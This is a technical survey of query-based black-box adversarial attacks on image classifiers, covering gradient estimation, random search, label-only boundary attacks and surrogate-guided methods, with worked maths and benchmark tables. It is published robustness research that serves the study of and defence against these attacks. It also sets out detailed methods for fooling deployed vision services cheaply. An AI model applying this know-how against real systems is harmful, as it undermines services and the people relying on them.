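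*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids computing the full gradient. The attack picks 128 values at random, estimates the derivative for each, updates only those values, and then repeats with another 128. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, it minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a margin. If an online service returns probabilities instead of the raw scores used in the margin, the attacker can still recover the margin, because the difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between the two scores.

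ZOO attacked Inception-v3, whose inputs have 268,203 values. To shrink the search, Chen and colleagues optimised a 32×32 colour pattern, which has 3,072 values, and enlarged it to cover the image. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.20. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with an average distortion of 0.37. ZOO made up to 192,000 derivative estimates per image, each of which took two queries, for a total of 384,000. Chen and colleagues point out that 192,000 is less than the number of pixel values, but most of the reduction in queries comes from the smaller search space, because 192,000 estimates are enough to update each value of the small pattern about 62 times.

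A 32×32 pattern was too coarse for some images. For a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, Chen and colleagues enlarged the pattern to 64×64 and then 128×128 as the attack went on. They also sampled more often from regions where earlier changes had been large. The network labelled the bagel "grand piano" after about 3.9 million queries. The attack failed when they used the largest pattern size from the start.

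### Random directions

Two queries can also measure the slope of the loss along a direction u that changes every pixel at once:

s(u) = [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ g · u,

where g is the input gradient and σ sets the size of the probe. Suppose the components of u are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Component i of (g · u)u is then

gᵢuᵢ² + (the sum of gⱼuⱼuᵢ over all j ≠ i).

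On average uᵢ² is 1 and each product uⱼuᵢ is 0, which leaves gᵢ. Multiplying the slope by the direction therefore gives the right gradient on average, and taking the mean over n directions reduces the error:

ĝ = [s(u₁)u₁ + … + s(uₙ)uₙ] / n.

At (0.3, 0), the two-pixel function L = u + v − 2uv from the PGD example has the gradient (1, 0.4). Take σ = 0.1. In the direction (1, 1), the two queries return losses of 0.42 and 0.14, so the slope is 1.4. In the direction (1, −1), they return 0.38 and 0.26, so the slope is 0.6. The average of slope times direction is

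½ [1.4 × (1, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −1)] = (1, 0.4),

which is the true gradient. With (1, −1) alone, the estimate would be (0.6, −0.6), and the second sign would be wrong. A small enough step along that estimate still raises the loss, because the measured slope shows which way is uphill. One-sided differences would give slopes of 1.2 and 0.8 and an estimate of (1, 0.2), because the loss is curved.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, derived the paired estimate from natural evolution strategies (NES), an optimisation method that maximises a function's average over random points around x instead of its value at x. With normally distributed noise u, the gradient of that average is the average of L(x + σu)u/σ, so the attacker can estimate it without differentiating L. Each sample includes the term L(x)u/σ, which averages to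 zero but is very noisy when σ is small, and pairing u with −u cancels this term.

They used the sign of the estimate in PGD, with 50 queries per estimate, steps of 0.01 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, the attack made Inception-v3 return the chosen class 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. One commercial image classifier at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a typical attack would have cost about $22. They estimated that their attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, but did not compare them directly because ZOO works with ℓ2 distortion.

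These experiments assume that the target accepts fractional pixel values. The probes had a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit level, and ZOO's were ten times smaller. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round away most of a probe this small, so the attacker would need larger probes.

A service may also return a score only for its top class, so the attacker initially has no score for the class they want. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with an image of the target class and moved it towards the original image in stages. At each stage, they shrank the allowed distance from the original as far as possible without losing the target label, then used NES to raise the target's probability again. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a varying number of labels.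 With a budget of 0.1, they made the service label a photograph of skiers "dog", but they showed only this one example.

### Why rough estimates work

The quality of an estimate depends on the number of directions and the number of pixels. Let u₁, …, u_q be random perpendicular directions of length 1. Adding up slope times direction gives the part of the gradient that lies in the space they span, and its squared cosine with the full gradient is

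[(g · u₁)² + … + (g · u_q)²] / ‖g‖₂².

For a complete set of d perpendicular directions, these terms add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem. Since the directions are random, each term averages 1/d, so q directions capture q/d of the gradient's squared length on average. In the two-pixel example, (1, 1) captures 84% and (1, −1) captures 16%, for an average of one half.

For a 224×224 colour image, 50 pairs of queries give a q/d of 0.00033 and a cosine near 0.018. A cosine of 0.5 would take 37,632 pairs. The formula still holds approximately for NES, which draws its directions independently, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

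A cosine of 0.018 with the gradient can be enough because white-box attacks often have far more power than they need, which is also why a poorly aligned surrogate can work. Over many steps, the useful parts of the estimates also add up, while their errors mostly cancel. At 50 queries per estimate, the median NES attack took 231 steps and measured 5,775 directions. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the sum of the estimates would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, compared with 0.01 for a single estimate.

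PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient's components. If those components are roughly normally distributed, a cosine of 0.018 means about 50.6% of the estimated signs are right. Over 150,528 values, that gives about 1,750 more right signs than wrong ones, while random guessing typically gives a difference of about 388 in either direction.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how many of the gradient's signs an attacker needs to get right. They took one FGSM step with a budget of 0.05, using the correct sign for a random 20% of pixel values and a random sign for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images, though this may include images it misclassified without an attack. Getting 60% of the signs right with random directions would take about 14,000 pairs of queries. The experiment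 shows that a partly wrong gradient can be enough, but it does not explain how NES succeeds with far worse estimates, which depends more on accumulation over many steps.

### Using earlier steps and neighbouring pixels

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. With far fewer queries than pixels, the NES estimate nearly matches the least-squares estimate, which has the smallest error in that case. To do much better, the attacker has to use prior knowledge, and Ilyas and colleagues identified two sources.

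The gradient estimate from one step of an attack can be a good starting point for the next, because successive gradients can be similar. Along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet images, their cosine similarity was about 0.9. Durgule's results for adversarially trained networks suggest that this similarity may be weaker for robust models.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and give all the pixels in a tile the same change. With tiles k pixels wide, the number of unknowns falls by a factor of k². For a 224×224 colour image and 8×8 tiles, it falls from 150,528 to 2,352.

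Tiling discards detail, but it helps if the gradients at neighbouring pixels are even slightly similar. If c is the cosine between the gradient and its tiled average, q random directions in the smaller space capture on average c²k²q/d of the gradient's squared norm, compared with q/d in the full space. Tiling therefore helps whenever c is above 1/k, which is about what c would be if neighbouring gradients were unrelated. Ilyas and colleagues found that the cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

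Their attack, Bandits, combines the two ideas in a running guess w at the gradient. It takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player sees only the result of the action chosen. The attack draws a random direction u and uses two queries to find out whether moving the guess towards u or away from it would improve its match with the gradient:

w ← w + η · u · [L(x + h(w + su)) − L(x + h(w − su))] / (hs),

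where η, h and s are small step sizes. It then moves the image along w and keeps w for the next round. With tiling, w and u have one value per tile and colour channel.

The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries each. The query counts are averages over successful attacks:

| Attack | Success, ℓ∞ | Queries, ℓ∞ | Success, ℓ2 | Queries, ℓ2 |
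|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandits without tiles | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandits with tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

Average query counts that include only successful attacks favour methods that fail on difficult images. Under the ℓ∞ budget, Bandits without tiles appears to need slightly more queries than NES, but it succeeds on images where NES fails. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 1,214 queries without tiles and 703 with them.

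### Random search

Gradient estimation uses small probes to measure slopes of the loss, and the attacker updates the image only after combining these measurements. In random search, every query tests a full candidate image, and the attacker replaces the current image with the candidate only if the candidate has a higher loss. The size of the increase does not matter, and any query can produce the final adversarial example.

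SimBA (Guo and colleagues, 2019) is a simple version. It draws a direction from a set of perpendicular ones, such as single pixel values, and tries a small step forwards, then backwards if that fails. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that the small steps make the attack slow to use up its budget, and that no later step can undo a poor one because all the steps are perpendicular.

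Square Attack uses nearly the full budget from the start. In its ℓ∞ version, each pixel value is always ε above or below the original, except where the limits of the pixel range prevent this. The attack has four steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and set each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
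3. Query the target, and keep the change if the margin between the true class and its strongest rival shrinks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

With 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, and four more times later. On a 224×224 image, squares that start at 5% of the area shrink from 50 pixels wide to about 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to these patterns. The ℓ2 version stays within its perturbation budget by erasing the perturbation in one window to strengthen it in another.

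The two-pixel function shows why corners are useful. FGSM ended at (1, 1), where the loss is 0. Flipping the sign of the second value gives (1, −1), where the loss is 2, the highest in the square. Random search keeps that flip and rejects any flip back. From any of the four corners, it needs at most one accepted flip to reach a maximum, and it cannot stall at the saddle at (0.5, 0.5) because it visits only corners.

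A network has far too many corners to search this way, and the search is not guaranteed to find the best one. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their attack converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point could be a saddle.

### Comparisons from 2026

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared SimBA and Square Attack with their own method, RIBA. For each image, RIBA trains a very small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. It reuses each query for many training updates. The table gives the success rate, followed by the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks. Each attack could make at most 10,000 queries per image. All the attacks were untargeted, and the target model had classified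 every image correctly before the attack.

| Target | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 99.8%; 233, 116 | 100%; 147, 67 | 100%; 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 84.8%; 1,567, 1,021 | 99.6%; 221, 31 | 99.2%; 239, 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 80.4%; 1,154, 690 | 99.9%; 204, 102 | 100%; 311, 79 |

Square Attack's median of 31 queries is too few to estimate a gradient in any detail for an image with 268,203 values. The attack evidently succeeds on many images because its coarse patterns already disturb the network. Its median was more than three times as high on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes work less well on non-convolutional networks.

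RIBA's median query count on the transformer was 22.5% below Square Attack's, but its mean was 52% higher, so an attacker with many images to perturb would need more queries in total with RIBA. On CIFAR-10, RIBA had both the lower median and the lower mean. Without the logarithm that ZOO introduced, RIBA's average on 200 CIFAR-10 images rose from 107 queries to 579.

The most useful measure depends on whether the attacker needs to limit calls to the target or images sent. RIBA can send several candidates in one call, and batches of eight reduced the average number of calls from 107 to 24. Those 24 calls still contain about 190 images, so batching helps only if calls are more expensive or more conspicuous than images.

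Square Attack also outperforms Bandits when queries are scarce. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) gave each attack at most 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded 99.5% of the time with an average of 134 queries, while Bandits succeeded 87.1% of the time with an average of 252. On ViT-B/16, the success rates were 97.9% for Square Attack and 76.5% for Bandits. The rates were much closer on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at 99.4% and 98.0%. On that model they also tested SignHunter, which flips the signs of progressively smaller blocks of the perturbation and keeps each flip that helps. It succeeded 99.0% of the time but needed about twice as many queries as Square Attack.

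The ranking reverses when the attacker does not perturb pixels directly. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. They had it reconstruct each photograph and let the attack alter the model's internal representation of the image along the way. The table shows the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet models after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

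| Attack | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD resembles NES but uses one-sided differences, so it can try almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries. This may explain its slight lead. Chen and colleagues attribute the ranking to how much of the representation each query changes. The most successful attacks change all of it, while SimBA changes one coordinate at a time. Square Attack also loses the advantage it gets from patterns designed for convolutional filters. These results are not comparable with those of the pixel attacks above, because no norm limits how far the final image may be from the original.

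### When the target returns only a label

When the target returns only labels, finite differences of the loss don't work, because almost every small change leaves the label the same and gives a measured slope of zero. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by making 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and counting how often the target returned the label they wanted. They used this score in the attack that starts from an image of the target class. Each gradient estimate used 50 points and 50 noisy copies of each point, so it took 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries.

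Ray search is much cheaper. It replaces the missing loss with the distance to the decision boundary. For a direction r, let D(r) be the smallest λ > 0 for which the target misclassifies

x + λr / ‖r‖₂.

The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but D, the distance to the boundary in a given direction, changes gradually with the direction wherever the boundary is smooth. The attacker can therefore minimise D by gradient descent, and the direction with the lowest D gives the smallest adversarial perturbation.

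To measure D, the attacker finds a point on the ray that the target misclassifies and then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Narrowing an interval of length 10 to 0.01 takes ten queries. The OPT method estimates the gradient of D from finite differences, so it must repeat this search for every direction it tries.

Its successor, Sign-OPT, needs only one query per direction. To find out whether D rises or falls when the direction changes from r to r + σu, the attacker queries the point at distance D(r) along the new direction. If the target still returns the correct label, the boundary is farther away in the new direction; otherwise it is closer.

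Suppose the original image is at (0, 0) and the target misclassifies every point (u, v) where u + 2v is at least 2. In the direction (1, 0), the boundary is at distance 2. At the same distance in the direction (1, 0.1), the attacker reaches (1.99, 0.20), where u + 2v is 2.39 and the label is wrong. In the direction (1, −0.1), u + 2v is only 1.59 and the label is still right. The attacker should therefore turn towards higher v. The boundary is closest in the direction (1, 2), at a distance of 0.89.

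Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out how much accuracy the one-query test sacrifices. If Sign-OPT uses q random perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine between its estimate and the true gradient of D is

[1 + 2(q − 1)/π] / d.

Exact slopes would give a squared cosine of q/d, and for large q the signs retain about 2/π, or 64%, of that. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 200 directions, the cosine is about 0.20 with signs and 0.26 with exact slopes. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as significant, but signs make better use of the queries. If each exact slope takes ten queries, 200 queries yield only 20 slopes, and their average squared cosine is less than a sixth of that from 200 signs.

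Other label-only attacks move along the boundary. The Boundary Attack of 2018 starts from an image that the target already misclassifies. It takes random steps along the boundary and towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. HopSkipJump replaces much of this random walk with an estimate of the direction across the boundary. At a point on the boundary, it tests random nearby images and averages their directions from that point, reversing those where the label is right. It steps in the average direction, then searches back towards the original image for a closer boundary point.

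These attacks usually succeed in finding a misclassified image, so researchers compare the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the mean ℓ2 distortions:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 2,000 | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
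| 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

HopSkipJump was better at first, but Sign-OPT was better by 5,000 queries. A distortion of 37.8 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image changes each value by about 25/255, and a distortion of 4.6 changes each by about 3/255. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful if its distortion is below about 12.3, which is 8/255 per value when spread evenly. Triangle Attack, which restricts the search to a smaller set of frequency patterns, had a mean distortion of 12.1 after 2,000 queries.

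Targeted attacks still need more queries. On the same transformer, Sign-OPT's mean ℓ2 distortion was 16.5 after 8,000 queries and 8.3 after 20,000. Changing every value by 0.05, the limit in the 2018 experiment, gives an ℓ2 distortion of 19.4. The comparison is loose because the norms and models differ, and an ℓ2 attack may change some values by more than 0.05. Even so, the number of queries needed for a targeted label-only attack has probably fallen more than a hundredfold from 2.7 million.

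Minimising the distance also leaves the finished image at the boundary, where rounding its colour values can restore the correct label. Chen, Cheng and colleagues observed this when they adapted HopSkipJump to their diffusion model and attacked a ResNet-50. After 360 queries per image, the network classified 37.9% of the images correctly. After 7,200 queries, the perturbed images were closer to the originals, but accuracy had risen to 45.2% because many of them returned to their original class when saved with 8 bits per colour value.

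## Combining surrogate models with queries

A surrogate gives the attacker a full gradient for the cost of one backpropagation, but that gradient is only partly right for the target. Queries measure the target itself, but each one returns very little information. Attackers combine the two in several ways:

- They train the surrogate on labels obtained from the target, then run an ordinary transfer attack.
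- They include the surrogate's gradient among the directions they test when estimating the target's gradient.
- They let surrogates generate the perturbations, and use queries only to adjust a small number of settings.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked image classifiers that returned only labels, without access to their training data. The method builds its own training set:

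1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Send the new images to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the surrogate on all the images labelled so far.
4. From each image x with label c, make a new one, x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)), where F_c is the surrogate's output for class c.
5. Repeat from step 2 for several rounds.

Step 4 moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output, so the target's label for the moved image is a useful check on whether the two models agree. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the new images instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

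The training set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To limit the queries, Papernot and colleagues extended only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the first three, which reduced the total for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. They also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. With a neural network as the target, this raised the share of test images on which the surrogate and the target agreed from 78.0% to 89.3%. They suggest that reversing the sign helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range. Another possible reason is that positive steps raise the surrogate's score for the current class and so tend to lead away from the decision boundary, while negative steps lead towards it.

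Papernot and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest. They used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to attack MNIST classifiers that three commercial services had trained for the experiment. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.2% of the perturbed images. When the starting images were digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was only 67.0% accurate, but the attack still succeeded 78.7% of the time. After 800 queries, the misclassification rates were 96.2% for Amazon's classifier and 88.9% for Google's. These figures include the 5% to 8% of images that the classifiers got wrong even without perturbation. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, which is especially vulnerable to sign attacks. The rates also don't measure how much the target's labels helped, because large perturbations often transfer between independently trained MNIST models.

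The attacker makes these queries only once and can then attack any number of images. For the 10,000 test images, 800 queries average less than a tenth of a query per image. Later attacks such as LeBA and Simulator, which Krone and colleagues describe, keep updating the surrogate from the target's responses during the attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a rival method, argues that this updating improves results only slightly.

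### What a surrogate's gradient is worth

When the target returns scores, the attacker can measure the slope of the target's loss along p, the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and along q − 1 random directions perpendicular to p and to one another. The estimate of the target's gradient is the sum of each slope times its direction, as with purely random directions.

With the target's gradient also scaled to length 1, its part along p has a squared length of α², so the remainder has a squared length of 1 − α². The remainder lies in a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the q − 1 random directions capture on average (q − 1)/(d − 1) of its squared length. The expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

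α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1).

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove an equivalent formula in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*. They also show that, for smooth convex functions, a simple gradient method's guaranteed progress per step is proportional to this squared cosine.

For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528. With q = 50 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.0103, compared with 0.00033 for 50 random directions. The surrogate's gradient contributes 0.01 of this, as much as about 1,500 random directions, and the other 49 directions add about 0.0003.

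A useless surrogate does little harm here. If α is 0, one of the 50 measurements is wasted, and the squared cosine is about 2% lower than with 50 random directions. The attacker does not need to know α in advance, since a slope near zero gives p almost no weight and a negative slope reverses it. On average, the surrogate's gradient is better than a random direction whenever |α| exceeds 1/√d, which is 0.0026 for this image.

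The formula describes a single estimate. Over many steps, the errors from new random directions mostly cancel, while the surrogate may make similar errors each time. A 31-fold improvement in the squared cosine therefore doesn't mean the attack needs 31 times fewer queries.

### Mixing the surrogate's gradient with random directions

The prior-guided random gradient-free attack (P-RGF) mixes the surrogate's gradient into every direction it tests. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use directions of the form

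u = √λ · p + √(1 − λ) · r,

where r is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to p. Setting λ = 0 ignores the surrogate, and λ = 1 uses nothing else.

To choose λ, the attack first estimates α. The slope along p gives the component of the target's gradient in that direction. To estimate the gradient's full length, the attack measures the slopes along ten random directions, averages their squares, multiplies the average by d and takes the square root. It re-estimates the length only every ten steps because the length usually changes slowly.

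Cheng and colleagues then derive the best λ. It is 0 when α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), and 1 when α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). For the 224×224 image and q = 50, these limits correspond to cosines of about 0.0026 and 0.026. With α = 0.1, the attack would follow the surrogate's gradient for that step and skip the 50 random measurements. In their experiments, the surrogate's gradient became less accurate as the attack went on, and the attack relied on it less.

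The experiments used untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries for successful attacks. The coarse grid gives neighbouring pixels the same change, as the tiles in Bandits do.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 97.7%; 1,309 | 99.8%; 749 | 99.6%; 673 |
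| P-RGF | 98.1%; 745 | 99.6%; 331 | 99.6%; 265 |
| Random directions on a coarse grid | 99.1%; 910 | 100%; 372 | 99.7%; 429 |
| P-RGF on a coarse grid | 99.1%; 649 | 99.8%; 250 | 99.6%; 232 |

The surrogate saved 43% to 61% of the queries without the grid and 29% to 46% with it. The saving was largest on the ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate. Fixing λ at 0.5 saved only 5% to 15% and slightly lowered the success rates, so the attack's check on the surrogate's quality matters.

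The check does not always prevent failure. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, tested P-RGF on three MNIST networks. It succeeded on 68.5%, 39.9% and 90.4% of images, compared with 97.9%, 90.3% and almost 100% for NES, which uses no surrogate. They argue that gradient information is local and can mislead. A measurement at the current image cannot show whether a promising direction will stop helping a short distance away. But they tested the version with the coarse grid, which may work poorly on small images of digits, so the surrogate may not have caused the lower success rates.

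### Prior-OPT for label-only access

Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, searches for the direction in which the target's decision boundary is closest. Ma and colleagues use a surrogate to guide this search. They find the surrogate's boundary along the current direction, which takes no queries, and differentiate the surrogate's margin there with respect to the direction, holding the distance fixed. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, and they use it as p.

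The simplest way to use p is to treat it like one of Sign-OPT's random directions and use one query to find out whether the boundary gets closer or farther away. Ma and colleagues call this Prior-Sign-OPT. It wastes a good surrogate, because p gets the same weight as every random direction. Even if p matched the true gradient's direction exactly, an estimate with 200 directions would have a cosine of only 1/√200, or 0.07, with that gradient. Sign-OPT without a surrogate reaches about 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image. Prior-Sign-OPT beats that only if the cosine of p with the true gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

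Prior-OPT gives p a weight that reflects its quality:

1. Test each random direction with one query, and add the directions up with the resulting signs to form a single vector v.
2. Measure how quickly the boundary distance changes along p and along v, using a full boundary search for each.
3. Weight p and v by these two slopes.

With one surrogate, the expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²)[1 + 2(q − 2)/π]/(d − 1),

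where α now refers to the gradient of the boundary distance. A poor p gets little weight, but the attacker still pays for the boundary search that measures it.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods using untargeted attacks on ImageNet images. These are the mean ℓ2 distortions after a given number of queries:

| Target | Attack | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Sign-OPT | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
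| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 surrogate | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Vision transformer | Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 surrogate | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Vision transformer | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT surrogates | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

On the ResNet-101, Prior-OPT did better with 2,000 queries than Sign-OPT did with 5,000. On the transformer, the ResNet-50 surrogate helped at first but made the attack worse from 5,000 queries onwards, presumably because its gradient did not help enough to justify the queries used to measure it. Adding ConViT, itself a transformer, solved the problem.

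Surrogates helped targeted attacks much less. On the same transformer, Prior-OPT with both surrogates had a mean distortion of 12.7 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.3 for Sign-OPT. One difficulty is that a direction leading to the chosen class on the target model may lead to a different class on the surrogate.

An attacker can also use a surrogate just to choose the starting direction. Starting Prior-OPT from a PGD attack on the ResNet-50 reduced the distortion on the transformer after 1,000 queries from 42.8 to 29.1, but after 10,000 queries only from 5.2 to 5.0.

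### TREMBA: searching a learned code

Huang and Zhang's attack, TREMBA, uses surrogates to learn a compact description of perturbations that are likely to work. An encoder network turns the image into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh(decoder(z)).

The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so every code gives a perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Huang and Zhang trained the encoder and decoder together on 49,000 ImageNet images so that the perturbations fooled four convolutional surrogates. To attack a new target, TREMBA starts from the image's code and uses NES to optimize the code instead of the pixels.

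According to Cai and colleagues, the code has 1,568 values, 1/96 as many as a 224×224 colour image. Fifty random directions therefore capture on average 3.2% of the gradient's squared length in code space, compared with 0.033% in pixel space.

The table shows targeted attacks on ImageNet models, with "tench", a kind of fish, as the target class. The attacks used ε = 8/255 and at most 50,000 queries. The table gives the success rate, then the average number of queries. These averages include a penalty for attacks that succeeded on fewer images than the best attack.

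| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%; 12,283 | 95.7%; 12,538 |
| NES, starting from a transferred perturbation | 96.3%; 6,854 | 96.6%; 8,627 |
| P-RGF | 96.1%; 6,951 | 91.8%; 11,563 |
| P-RGF, starting from a transferred perturbation | 98.1%; 2,262 | 94.7%; 7,263 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8%; 40,195 | 32.0%; 37,628 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%; 853 | 98.5%; 1,124 |

AutoZOOM also searches a compact code, but its network learned only to reconstruct images. Its poor results show that the code has to describe useful perturbations as well as shrink the search space. TREMBA's perturbations for this class contained patterns resembling fish scales.

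TREMBA can produce only perturbations that its decoder can express, so it may fail on a target with different weaknesses, however many queries the attacker has. It also needs a separately trained network for each target class, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 networks.

### BASES: searching the weights of an ensemble

BASES, the attack by Cai and colleagues, reduces the search to 20 numbers. It runs PGD on a weighted sum of the losses of 20 surrogates and uses the target's scores to adjust the weights:

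1. Give every surrogate the same weight, craft a perturbation and send the result to the target.
2. If the attack fails, pick one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered. Rescale each set to sum to 1.
3. Run PGD with each set of weights and send both images to the target.
4. Keep the weights that gave the lower attack loss, and move on to the next surrogate.

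For example, with three surrogates and a step of 0.1, the first two trials would use weights of about (0.39, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.26, 0.37, 0.37). The attack stops as soon as one image succeeds.

The first query is a plain ensemble transfer attack, which makes it easy to see what the later ones add. In targeted attacks on VGG-19 with a budget of 16/255, the first query succeeded on 54% of images, and 50 queries raised this to 96%. Cai and colleagues also compared BASES with earlier attacks that use surrogates. The others could make up to 500 queries per image and BASES only 50. These are the results on VGG-19:

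| Attack | Targeted success | Mean queries | Untargeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | almost 0% | – | 93.5% | 156 |
| ODS | 49.0% | 261 | 99.9% | 38 |
| GFCS | 89.1% | 101 | 100% | 14 |
| TREMBA | 89.2% | 92 | 99.7% | 2.4 |
| BASES | 95.9% | 3.0 | 99.8% | 1.2 |

ODS tests directions that change a surrogate's outputs in varied ways. GFCS follows surrogate gradients and falls back on ODS when they fail. BASES has no such fallback, so it uses up its queries and fails if no weighting of its surrogates fools the target.

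The targets in this comparison suited BASES because its surrogates included close relatives of all three. It had VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, as well as close relatives of DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer. Surrogates also need to be trained similarly to the target. Djilani and colleagues found that switching to robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate against the most robust ImageNet models from 1.26% to 12.55%.

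BASES can also attack a target that returns only labels. Cai and colleagues tuned the weights against VGG-19, saved the perturbation from every round, and tried them in order on six other models. Targeted attacks on five of these succeeded almost every time. On ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% on the first attempt to 63%. The labels these six models returned did not influence the weights, so the gain came from trying many strong, slightly different perturbations. Some of BASES's advantage on targets that return scores may have the same cause.

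### Choosing between transfer, queries and both

An attacker who cannot query the target can only use plain transfer. Plain transfer is also sensible when the target resembles the available surrogates and any wrong label will do. BASES averaged 1.2 queries in its untargeted attacks on VGG-19, so the first image, which was purely transferred, succeeded at least 80% of the time. An attacker who can make even a few queries loses little by trying such an image first. If it fails, continuing from it can increase the number of queries needed. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121 with ε = 0.05, Huang and Zhang found that starting P-RGF from a transferred perturbation raised its average from 436 queries to 1,049.

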